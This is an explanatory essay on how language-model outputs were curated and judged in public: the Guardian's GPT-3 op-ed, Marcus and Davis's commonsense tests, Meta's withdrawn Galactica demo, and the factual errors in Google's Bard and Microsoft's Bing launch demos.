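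Fontanella-Khan replied that running one essay would have lost the variety, while running all eight "would have seemed like just too much". She said the outputs ranged from cheeky to earnest, and at times read like a rant in an online restaurant review. She had put the piece through the process she would use for a human writer, and considered it "representative of what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be".

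That is a fair description of a curated sample, but the headline led readers to expect something else. The comparison with human writers also fails because readers of the robot essay mostly wanted to know what the machine could do, and every improvement made that harder to see. When an editor improves a columnist's article, readers get a better argument and lose nothing. RMIT wrote in an explainer that a reader might be astonished at how "coherent and stylistically consistent" the essay was, which is nearly the opposite of how Fontanella-Khan described the outputs. The *Guardian* could have kept its edited version and put the eight originals on a separate page.

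### Marcus and Davis: choosing the failures

Critics of GPT-3 also selected samples. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and founder of Robust.AI, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in *MIT Technology Review* on 22 August 2020. OpenAI had put off their repeated requests for access while giving the media wide access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. Most of the tests were brief stories for GPT-3 to continue.

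The article prints six failures. In one, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer whose suit is stained goes to court in a bathing suit. In a third, the host of a dinner party has to get a table through a narrow doorway and cuts the door in half with a table saw. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had "only the dimmest sense" of what words mean.

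The six failures in Marcus and Davis's article show that GPT-3 sometimes failed, but not how often. A model that passed 90% of 157 tests would still fail about 16, more than the six in the article. Criticizing Marcus and Davis for picking failures therefore follows the same logic as criticizing a page of picked successes. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion wrote that critics were even keener to share bad samples than other people were to share good ones.

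Marcus and Davis did more than most to let readers check their results. Their article links to a complete list of their tests, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), which they published "for the sake of full disclosure". They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers among 157 tests. They called these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be difficult, and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, dropped the ones that the game answered reasonably, and kept no record of how many they dropped. The list also contains near-duplicates. The grape juice story accounts for four of the 70 failures, because they ran it at two settings, noticed a missing word, and ran it at both settings again.

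The most serious gap is the missing record of how many prompts AI Dungeon answered well. If it was only a few, the list would be a fair picture of GPT-3 on hard questions, but if it was hundreds, the list would leave out most of a much better performance. The filter was also unreliable. GPT-3 gave good answers in 45% of the tests, even though the game had handled the same prompts badly. Part of the reason may be that the game ran a modified version of the model. Part may be luck, because outputs are random and some prompts that fail once should be expected to succeed when run again.

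The list also includes successes that the article left out. Marcus and Davis had run most prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7 with some other adjustments. For a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the article printed the continuation from 0.7, which changed the subject to the Cremation Association of North America. At temperature 0, the cigarette got stuck in the glass, which they marked as a success. For the dining table story, the article printed the continuation from temperature 0, in which the door was sawed in half. At 0.7, the table was taken apart, another success. The article gave neither the settings nor the other results, but readers could find both by following the link. The grape juice story failed at both settings.

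Marking the outputs also required judgement. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But they did not penalise GPT-3 for merely repeating the prompt.

### Can a failure be the prompt's fault?

The other reply to these tests was Sabeti's principle that a failed attempt counts only against the prompt, so the tests might reveal more about the prompts than about GPT-3. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* made a similar point about settings. At temperature 0, a model that answers a question wrong once will usually answer it wrong on every try, even if generating several answers at a higher temperature and ranking them would nearly always find the right one.

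Marcus and Davis had expected this reply and tested it on the grape juice story. They added an introduction explaining that some mixtures are dangerous and others are safe, and offered two answers, "dangerous" or "safe". GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". But they argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that this did little to defend GPT-3, because "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will produce the right answer. The correct answer is also weak evidence of understanding, since random guessing would be right half the time.

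The two sides were largely defending different claims. Sabeti's principle is about what GPT-3 can do at all, and a failed prompt is weak evidence that it can't do something. Marcus and Davis were asking whether someone could trust its answers. A person who needs to know whether a drink is safe can't keep rewording the question until the answer is right, because that requires knowing the answer already. Their examples are good evidence that GPT-3's answers couldn't be trusted in this way, and Brown and colleagues had already reported that it had trouble with "common sense physics", such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. The stronger conclusion, that GPT-3 had no sense of how words relate to the world, doesn't follow from selected failures, and the 71 successes are some evidence against it.

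The argument resumed in 2022, after OpenAI had improved GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander ran the six failed prompts from the article on the newer version. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) objected that Alexander was "tipping the scales", because someone who retests only past failures can detect improvement but not deterioration. As an example of deterioration, they gave a puzzle in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 answered seven, correctly, in 2020 and five in 2022.

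Their objection is sound, and chance alone could have produced much of Alexander's result. If each of the six prompts had the same 45% success rate as the 2020 list, an unchanged model would get at least four right about a quarter of the time.

Davis and Marcus then reran 80 examples, nearly the whole list, and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate rose from 45% to 50%, a difference that chance could easily explain in samples of this size. They found the new answers less bizarre and the mistakes subtler, which a count of successes doesn't capture. Their comparison is fairer because they reran the old successes along with the old failures, but it still covers only prompts that had passed the AI Dungeon filter.

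Davis later gave readers a label much like the one OpenAI had used for GPT-2, but for a selection that favored failures. The introduction to *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) describes the results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically". It mentions about ten examples of one story that GPT-3 got right and Davis left out.

Published prompts can end up in a later model's training data, which would make them a less reliable test of that model. The forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on those questions and suggested rewording them. Another commenter had already reworded a couple, and GPT-4 did just as well.

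## Galactica: a public demo withdrawn after three days

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 and GPT-3, most people could judge them only by outputs that someone else had picked. Meta released Galactica, its language model for science, on 15 November 2022 with a research paper and a website where anyone could test the model with their own prompts. Over the next two days, users posted outputs from the site that included invented references, confident nonsense and offensive articles, and Meta closed the demo on 17 November.

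### What Meta announced

Galactica came in five sizes, the largest with 120 billion parameters. Its training text contained 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. The rest included computer code, encyclopedias and databases of molecules and proteins. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) introduced the model as one that "can store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge".

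The team belonged to Papers with Code, a website for machine-learning research that Meta had acquired in 2019. In its launch tweet, reproduced in *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean* (Greene, 2022), the team promised that Galactica could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more. The demo's website described it as "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe" and displayed prompts from several sciences with their outputs. In one example, Galactica looked for an error in a formula.

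On launch day, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that a user could type a text and Galactica would generate "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022) quotes the tweet.

The website also warned visitors that Galactica could make things up and sound highly confident while doing so. The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier* quotes one warning that began "NEVER FOLLOW ADVICE FROM A LANGUAGE MODEL". It is hard to see how a visitor could have followed that warning and also used the site as an interface to scientific knowledge.

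### Scores and examples in the paper

Taylor and colleagues mainly compared Galactica with other language models, and it often scored higher. Asked to write 434 equations from their names, it got 68.2% right, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored 20.4%, against 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text, scored 33.6%. Galactica also set records on two sets of medical questions, with 77.6% on PubMedQA and 52.9% on MedMCQA. Jim Fan, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, called the model "a huge milestone", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica*.

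These results support the claim that Galactica was one of the best language models for science at the time. They are much weaker evidence that a scientist could rely on it, since it got nearly a third of the equations and four-fifths of the MATH problems wrong.

The sample outputs in the paper gave a better impression than the scores. Four of them can be set beside the average for the same task:

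| Task | Example in the paper | Result on the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Write an equation, given its name | Bessel's equation, correct | 68.2% correct |
| Predict the products of a chemical reaction | Sulfuric acid and table salt, correct | 43.1% correct |
| List keywords for a protein | An elephant protein, all 23 keywords correct | F1 score of 42.6% |
| Describe what a protein does | A rock hyrax protein, identical to the reference text | ROUGE-L score of 0.272 |

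The F1 score falls when a model leaves out correct keywords or adds wrong ones, and a perfect list scores 100%. ROUGE-L measures how much two texts share the same words in the same order, and identical texts score 1. Both protein examples are therefore far above the average. Taylor and colleagues printed the averages close to the examples, called the hyrax description "a perfect prediction", and noted that the training data contained very similar proteins from a horse and a pygmy hippopotamus. A careful reader of the paper could correct for the selection, unlike someone who saw only the examples.

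The scores most relevant to LeCun's promise come from three citation tests. In the first, Galactica had to name the paper that introduced a given machine-learning method or data set. In the second, it had to do the same for concepts from other fields. In the third, it received a passage from a real paper, cut off at a citation, and had to supply the reference the author had used.

| Test | Number of cases | Galactica | Best search-based system |
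|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning concepts | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Concepts from other fields | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Citations in context | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

The third score may understate Galactica's accuracy, because a different paper could have been just as suitable. In the first two tests there was usually one right answer. If an article needed five such references, each with an independent 69.1% chance of being right, all five would be right 16% of the time. At 51.9%, the figure drops to 4%. Galactica beat the search systems in these tests, but a language model can invent a paper, whereas a search system only returns papers from its index.

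Taylor and colleagues knew of this danger. In their discussion of earlier work, they wrote that models may blend information together, which they called hallucination. Under future work, they listed a way to verify that outputs are "correct and factual", which they considered critical for "production applications". But their list of limitations includes problems such as the lack of paywalled papers in the training data, a bias towards citing popular papers, and the model's lack of information about the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, and does not mention invented facts or references.

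### What users got

Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, posted tests of Galactica on Twitter. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," Black wrote, as quoted in Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*. Some of the articles Galactica wrote for Black credited real researchers with papers that did not exist, or pointed to nonexistent code. Black feared an era of "deep scientific fakes", in which such references would slip into real submissions and other authors would copy them.

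Gary Marcus, who had also tested GPT-3, got an encyclopedia article about himself from Galactica. By his count, 85% of it was false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). This is an unusually good check because Marcus knew the facts without looking them up.

Tristan Greene, a journalist at The Next Web, deliberately got Galactica to produce harmful texts. They included a research paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass, which recommended it as a source of "dietary silicon", and an encyclopedia entry on the benefits of being white. One output described white people as "the only race that has a history of civilization". Meta had added a filter to block sensitive queries, but it let Greene's through and blocked legitimate ones. Vice reported that Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS".

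Other outputs were less dramatic. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* reports that when its two academic writers asked about concepts from their own fields, Galactica used "all the right buzzwords" but mixed up the details of related algorithms. *Generating research papers reveals our cliches*, a post on the blog jill/txt, describes a generated research proposal on the harms of machine vision. According to the proposal, there would be plenty of literature on those harms, but a "potential challenge" was that work relating them to feminist and posthumanist theories might be hard to find. The blogger supposed that this wasn't wrong, and thought a new master's student might write something similar. Mistakes like those in the algorithm answers could do more damage to a scientist's work than the crushed-glass paper, which few readers would believe.

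### Why the references came out wrong

Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, gave part of the explanation in Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. He said that citations had worked "really well" but that the team had raised the demo's temperature to 0.7 to get better prose, which made the references less accurate.

Galactica wrote each reference as a title and an author's name. Some variation is harmless in ordinary prose, where many wordings are acceptable, but a title has only one correct wording. Suppose that at some point in a title the right token has a probability of 80% at temperature 1 and a wrong one has 20%. At temperature 0 the software never picks the wrong token, but at 0.7 it does so about 12% of the time, and Galactica may then continue with a plausible title that belongs to no paper. If a title has three such points,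 about a third of the attempts will include at least one wrong token.

The team had also considered giving every paper an ID code for Galactica to use in citations. Taylor and colleagues chose titles after finding that they gave more accurate predictions overall, although smaller models were more prone to invent them.

The setting can't explain everything, because a correct reference existed for every test prompt, but many users wrote prompts for which none existed. When asked for an article on the benefits of eating glass, for example, Galactica had no sound study to cite. It was a base model, which its developers had trained to continue text but not to refuse or question requests. The most likely continuation of a title about the benefits of something is an article that lists benefits, with references in the usual places.

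Later research tools address invented references by searching a database of real papers and copying the reference details from it, so the language model never has to write them. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, writes that this "virtually eliminates" invented references, although a tool can still misreport what a real paper found. Taylor and colleagues had noted the "strong case" for adding search but wanted to see how far a model could get without it. Tay also qualifies Black's forecast by noting that references to nonexistent papers were already circulating before language models, and that one of them had collected 43 citations on Google Scholar.

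### What Meta closed and what it left open

Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, according to Vice. It had been online for about two days spread over three dates, so accounts differ on whether it lasted two days or three. In the announcement, reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), Papers with Code thanked users for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now", but the demo never came back.

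According to the same tweet, the models remained available to researchers who wanted to reproduce the paper's results. In practice, anyone could download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, still hosts them. The page for Meta AI's *Galactica 120B* lists the model sizes and intended uses, including citation prediction and "document generation". The largest model needs a server with several expensive chips, so closing the demo ended most people's access to it.

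Taking down the demo was an odd remedy for the danger critics described, because someone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers could still run Galactica, now without the website's filter or warnings. The people who lost access were mostly curious visitors and scientists without the hardware to run it, who could no longer check Meta's claims. For those with the hardware, though, the open weights made Galactica far easier to examine than GPT-2 had been at its launch.

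The software that Meta released with the weights also came with a more candid sample than those in the launch publicity. Its page on PyPI, a public index of software packages, shows the command for generating a lecture on the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, and its output. The text is sensible, but "Lecture 1" opens with a section numbered 13 and breaks off mid-explanation. The command includes the settings, so users can run it and compare the results.

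### Misuse or misdescription?

LeCun blamed the users, tweeting after the closure, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" When Greene raised the offensive outputs, LeCun pointed to the paper's section on toxicity and bias, where Taylor and colleagues report that Galactica produced toxic text less often than comparable models. They tested this by having it continue 5,000 randomly chosen prompts for 20 tokens each. The test is good evidence of how often Galactica would turn offensive without being asked to, but it doesn't show what would happen when a user asked for a whole article on a racist premise.

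According to The Decoder, LeCun also compared Galactica to a driving assistant, in that it could help people write papers but not replace their own thinking. The team had used it this way, to suggest missing citations and topics for the Galactica paper itself. An author who knows the field can quickly reject a bad suggestion.

The Conversation replied that a tool for explaining science has no use if only an expert can check the explanations, and that Galactica was at best "fancy autocomplete" for people who already knew the subject. The two positions are compatible, because LeCun's defence works for an expert drafting a paper. But Meta had also advertised summaries and encyclopedia articles, which people mostly read because they don't know the subject yet, and LeCun's tweet had promised a whole paper.

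Meta later described its intentions more modestly than it had at the launch. Gizmodo reported that a spokesperson had told CNET that Galactica was "not a source of truth" and that Meta had "no product plans" for it. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, called it "absolutely a research project" in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). She said people had suddenly expected to use it to write their papers, and "that's not the intent". Yet LeCun had told them to expect almost exactly that. Taylor also told Lambert that the team had "immediate product integrations" in mind and had agreed to build a writing assistant with Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers.

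There is no agreed explanation for the closure. LeCun said that abuse on Twitter had left the team distraught, while Pineau said that Meta wanted to make sure people were not "misled into using it". Taylor hinted to Lambert that there were other reasons, which would astonish people, but felt unable to share them.

Taylor has been more critical of the launch than LeCun has. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), Taylor wrote that the team of eight was "overstretched and lost situational awareness" and had released "a base model without checks". The team had hoped that four warnings about hallucination would be enough and wanted to learn what scientists would ask. Taylor wrote that journalists instead asked about things outside the model's field, and that "we should have known better". Taylor still considers the criticism overblown, as does Lambert.

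Shortly after the closure, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, took a position between the two camps in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (Ng, 2022). He praised the technical work and asked for less vitriol, but would have preferred Meta to assess the model more thoroughly before the demo, perhaps with a limited group of users. He suspected that distrust of Meta had made the reaction worse, since Stability AI had released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and met little criticism.

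The critics had selected their examples too, as GPT-3's critics had. Greene does not say how many prompts or tries the worst outputs took, and neither Vice nor The Decoder says how many tests Black's "all cases" refers to. Galactica's scores in the paper contradict Greene's claim that everything it produced was "demonstrably wrong". But one racist article is enough to show that the filter could fail, and Meta's own citation tests had already shown that Galactica often got references wrong.

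Visitors to the demo could choose the prompts and saw roughly what Galactica usually produced, because Meta did not curate the outputs. Meta could have made the model look much better by showing only the best of many tries. Taylor told Lambert that Galactica solved about 48% of the school-level math problems in a set called GSM8K on one try, and that when it had 100 tries per problem, at least one was right for 98% of them. The training data included the practice problems from that set.

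Meta overstated Galactica's abilities in its description of the model and its choice of examples. In *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) trace the episode to the gap between how Meta promoted the model and what it produced. They point out that Meta had released two other language models earlier in 2022, making more modest claims and describing their weaknesses more fully. One of these, the chatbot BlenderBot 3, also produced offensive statements in a public demo, but Meta did not withdraw it within days.

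OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, two weeks after Galactica. ChatGPT also made up facts, and VentureBeat noted that OpenAI said so plainly in its announcement. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months. OpenAI's candour can't fully explain the difference in reception, because ChatGPT was also easier to talk to and OpenAI had a less damaged reputation than Meta. But OpenAI had offered a chatbot for general use, so its users had less reason to expect a scientific authority.

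Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta had "probably misjudged" the expectations and had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use with its models. When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, it did not put up an open demo like Galactica's, and it made researchers fill in a form to get the weights. Asked why, LeCun said that the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". A week after the release, somebody leaked the Llama weights online.

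## Bard's telescope error and the errors in the Bing launch

Users and outside critics found most of Galactica's mistakes by typing in their own prompts, but in February 2023 Google and Microsoft published false answers in their own launch material. Both companies were under pressure from the success of ChatGPT, and they announced web search chatbots within a day of each other. Google's error became famous because its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the news broke. Microsoft's launch material contained more errors, but nobody pointed them out for almost a week.

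### Three days in February

On 6 February 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the chatbot Bard. Pichai (2023) wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* that Bard drew on the web to give "fresh, high-quality responses". Only "trusted testers" could use it at first, so everyone else had to judge it by Google's examples. One was a short animated clip in which a user asks which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope would suit a nine-year-old. According to one of the three bullet points in Bard's answer, the telescope had taken "the very first pictures of a planet" beyond our solar system.

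The answer looked good. It was short, suited a child and ended with a line about "the infinite wonders of the universe", which Olson (2023) quoted in NPR's *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*. The World Economic Forum's early report on the launch, *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023), called the answer's contents "colorful facts".

On Tuesday Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI technology. In the demonstration, Bing compared vacuum cleaners, planned a trip to Mexico City and summarized a company's financial results.

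On Wednesday Reuters reported that Bard's statement about the telescope was false. The Verge's *Google’s AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023) credits Reuters and *New Scientist* with spotting both the mistake and astronomers' objections to it on Twitter. One of the astronomers, Bruce Macintosh, director of the University of California Observatories, wrote that he had imaged such a planet 14 years before Webb was launched and suggested that Google "find a better example".

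A few hours after the Reuters report, Google held an event in Paris about AI in search. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, told the audience that "the only limit to search will be your imagination", according to the South China Morning Post's *Google’s ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*. By late morning in New York, Alphabet's shares were down 9%.

### Which telescope took the first picture

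Exoplanets, which are planets outside our solar system, are hard to photograph because the stars they orbit are so much brighter. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first picture of one, 2M1207 b, in 2004, according to NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010). Webb was not launched until 2021. Astronomers debated what 2M1207 b was for a year, until new images settled the matter, as the European Southern Observatory announced in *Yes, it is the Image of an Exoplanet* (2005).

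TechCabal's *How to lose $100 billion in one day, the Bard way* (2023) defended Bard's answer. It argued that the answer might have meant that Webb took the first picture of one particular planet, LHS 475 b, in which case Alphabet had lost 9% of its value over "a mere technicality". TechCabal seems to have picked the wrong planet. The first exoplanet Webb photographed was HIP 65426 b, and NASA (2022) announced the picture under the headline "NASA’s Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World".

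That headline may explain the mistake. If a language model reproduces most of the sentence but drops the word "its", a first for one telescope becomes a first for astronomy. This is a guess, because Google has not explained the error. Even if it is right, the answer is still wrong, because nothing in "the very first pictures of a planet" limits the claim to Webb, and a parent would naturally repeat it to a child as a first for humanity.

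Narrower readings of Bard's claim are also false. Webb did not take the first picture of HIP 65426 b, because astronomers had discovered that planet in 2017 with the Very Large Telescope and had already imaged it. Webb also did not take the first picture of an exoplanet from space, since NASA noted that the Hubble telescope had done so before. The claim is true only if it means that Webb had taken its own first picture of an exoplanet.

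### Did the error cost $100 billion?

Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% during Wednesday's trading and closed down 7.7%, according to the Reuters market report *Wall St falls after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink* (Valetkevitch, 2023). For a company worth well over a trillion dollars, that is a fall of about $100 billion in market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Google didn't lose that amount in cash.

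Many headlines blamed the error for the whole sum, including *Fortune*'s *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) and NPR's, which called it a "$100B mistake". *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organizations respond to AI incidents, still lists the loss among the error's legal and financial consequences.

Reporters at the time also described several other reasons for investors to sell:

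- The Paris event was a disappointment. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral said that it "failed to dazzle" and gave no details of how or when Google would build Bard into its main search engine.
- Microsoft had just announced a direct challenge to Google's most profitable business. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Gulf Business (2023) of a "narrative that Google's search business model is under threat".
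- Alphabet had reported a weak fourth quarter because advertisers were spending less.
- The whole market fell. The Nasdaq index, which is dominated by technology companies, lost 1.68% on a day when officials of the US central bank said that interest rates would rise further.

Roughly a fifth of Alphabet's loss can be attributed to the wider market's fall, since that is how much it would have lost if it had matched the Nasdaq. This estimate is probably a little high, because Alphabet is in the index and was the biggest drag on it that day. The remaining four-fifths includes the effects of the error, the Paris event, Microsoft's challenge and anything else specific to Alphabet.

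The timing makes it impossible to divide that remainder between the error and the event, because investors had news of both before regular trading began. Reuters had reported the error before Google's event started at 2:30 p.m. in Paris, which is 8:30 a.m. in New York, and the New York stock market opens at 9:30. CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google’s A.I. event* (2023) linked the same fall to the event in its headline.

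The causes of the sell-off also overlap. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told the South China Morning Post that it was "ChatGPT driven" and reflected a view that Bard was "playing major catch-up". Another analyst, Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson, said Google's scramble to catch up had led to a rushed announcement and a wrong answer. On that account, the error mattered to investors mostly as a sign that Google was behind. The wrong fact itself would hardly change Google's future profits, but rushing to catch up might.

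The shares fell just over 4% more on Thursday, bringing the two-day loss to about $160 billion, according to KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?*. The error was already widely known by then, which suggests that investors were worried about more than the clip. It probably contributed to Wednesday's fall, since so many people were talking about it, but nobody can say how much.

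### What Brereton found in the Bing demo

Microsoft's shares rose by about 3% on the Wednesday that Alphabet's fell. Microsoft's demonstration the day before contained more errors than Google's clip, but nobody had reported them yet, so the rise doesn't show that investors were willing to forgive such errors. The independent search researcher Dmitri Brereton published the first detailed check, *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), on dkb.blog on Monday 13 February. Brereton had not set out to look for errors, according to CNBC's *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*.

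The worst errors were in a financial summary. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, asked Bing for the key points of the latest quarterly results from Gap, the clothing company. The table compares Bing's summary with the results that Gap Inc. (2022) published. Adjusted figures leave out one-off items, such as write-downs connected with the Yeezy Gap clothing line.

| Item | Bing's summary | Gap's results |
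|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | The same |
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% is the unadjusted figure) |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 3.7 percentage points | 3.7 adjusted, 4.8 unadjusted |
| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
| Sales forecast | Growth in the low double digits for the year | A possible mid-single-digit fall in the fourth quarter |
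| Forecast operating margin | About 7% | None |
| Forecast earnings per share | $1.60 to $1.75 | None |

The error in the sales forecast is the most serious of these, because Gap expected a decline and Bing's summary predicted strong growth, which could have misled an investor into buying shares. The 5.9% and $0.42 figures don't appear in Gap's document, adjusted or not.

Brereton wrongly marked Bing's figure for the fall in adjusted merchandise margin as an error. He gave the fall as 4.8 points, but he had swapped the adjusted and unadjusted figures, and Bing's 3.7 was right. The second check of the demo, *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023), also overstated Bing's errors. It described all the key figures in the summary as inaccurate, although the sales figures at the top were correct.

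Mehdi then had Bing compare Gap with Lululemon, another clothing company, in a table. Zhao and colleagues found that three of the six figures for each company were wrong, and Brereton also rejected Gap's inventory figure. Bing gave Lululemon an operating margin of 20.7% instead of 19.0% and earnings of $1.65 per share instead of $2.00. It gave Gap $1.4 billion in cash, about twice the real $679 million. The table correctly showed that Lululemon was far more profitable than Gap for its sales, which made the errors harder to notice for a viewer with only a general idea of the two companies.

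The vacuum cleaner is a weaker example than it first seemed. Bing had listed the drawbacks of a Bissell handheld model for pet hair, including limited suction, enough noise to scare pets and a short 16-foot cord. Brereton objected that the product had no cord and that the article Bing cited said nothing about noise or suction. But Bissell also sold a corded version under the same name. After this came to light, Brereton added a note to the post, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who had repeated the criticism, apologized to Bing in an update. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, confirmed that the corded version has a 16-foot cord. Bing had apparently mixed up two real products, but a shopper who followed its citation would still have found a vacuum cleaner that didn't match the description.

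Bing also recommended five places for a night out in Mexico City. Brereton's complaints about these range from trivial to serious:

- **Cecconi's Bar.** Bing described a website for viewing the menu and making reservations. Brereton said there was no such website.
- **Primer Nivel.** Bing called it popular with young people. Brereton found one TripAdvisor review, from 2014, and no Facebook review later than 2016.
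- **El Almacén.** Bing called it rustic and charming but left out that it is one of the city's oldest gay bars. It also said that there were no ratings or reviews yet, though Google had about 500.
- **El Marra.** Bing again reported no reviews of a bar with many, and Brereton thought the opening hours might be wrong.
- **Guadalajara de Noche.** Brereton considered this description accurate.

Zhao and colleagues checked the opening hours and found that even the last entry was wrong. Bing listed the club as opening at 8 p.m., but it opened at 5:30. Bing listed El Almacén's hours as 5 p.m. to 11 p.m., but the listing they found had 7 p.m. to 3 a.m. They took the hours from restaurant and travel sites, which can be out of date, so this evidence is weaker than a company's published accounts.

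They also looked at items that Brereton had not covered. Bing's list of top Japanese poets included Gackt, a rock singer, and gave the wrong dates for the writer Eriko Kishida. Across 12 examples on Microsoft's demo page, they counted at least 21 statements that had no basis in the sources Bing cited. These statements were not necessarily false, but Microsoft presented the citations as a reason to trust Bing, and users were supposed to be able to check such statements against them.

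In another Google video, Bard gave a questionable answer about when to see the constellation Orion. The time of year it gave didn't match several websites, and the answer ignored the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres. This is a much milder fault, because the websites didn't quite agree with each other either.

### What the companies replied

A Google spokesperson told The Verge that the error "highlights the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers. The spokesperson added that Google would combine their feedback with its own tests so that answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". Pichai had written almost the same sentence in Monday's announcement, below the clip with the error. Google had therefore already planned the tester programme, although *When AI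 Fails, What's Next?* lists it as a longer-term change that followed the incident.

Microsoft's reply was similar. A spokesperson acknowledged that "there is still work to be done" and said the company wanted feedback because it expected mistakes during the preview. Microsoft had also warned Bing's users that "surprises and mistakes are possible" and told them to check the facts. Gordon (2023) added the spokesperson's statement to his *Fortune* article, *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, a day after publication. The article mentions no fall in Microsoft's shares.

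Both replies were reasonable as comments on the chatbots, but neither explained why the company had not checked the handful of answers it chose to publish. Willison asked, "Did no-one think to fact check the examples in advance?" Outside testers can help find errors across millions of possible questions, but Google could have checked one sentence about a telescope itself. Microsoft had the correct Gap figures open on the screen when Bing summarized them. Brereton described the demo as pre-recorded, and if so, Microsoft also had time to compare the summary with the figures.

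On the day Brereton's post appeared, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told a conference that mistakes like Bard's were why Google had hesitated to announce a rival to ChatGPT, according to Gordon.

### Why choosing good samples doesn't remove false ones

Nobody has reported how Google or Microsoft picked their examples, or how many answers they rejected. But anyone preparing a showcase can see at a glance whether an answer is fluent, relevant and the right length, while checking whether it is true takes a separate step.

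Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers contain a false statement, and false answers read just as well as true ones. Someone who generates 25 answers and publishes the best-written one gets an answer that is much better written than average, but still has a 20% chance of publishing a false statement, the same as someone who publishes the first answer.

Selecting striking answers can make a demo less accurate than the model's usual output, because a false statement can be more exciting than the truth. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are false, and a presenter would find 60% of the false answers striking enough to show but only 30% of the true ones. That gives 12 striking false answers and 24 striking true ones, so a third of the striking answers are false, compared with a fifth of all answers. The telescope clip may be an example, since "the very first pictures" of an exoplanet make a better story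 than one telescope's first picture.

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error, as with Galactica's references. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with three statements has an 86% chance of being entirely correct, while a table with 12 figures, like the one comparing Gap and Lululemon, has a 54% chance. Real errors tend to cluster, so these percentages are only a guide.

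Checking answers works much better than choosing among them. If a checker catches nine in ten of the false answers and passes all the true ones, the share of false answers falls from 20% to about 2.4%. Labels like those on OpenAI's GPT-2 samples would not have helped here. A "first try" label above the telescope clip would have shown readers how often Bard wrote that well, but the statement would still have been false.

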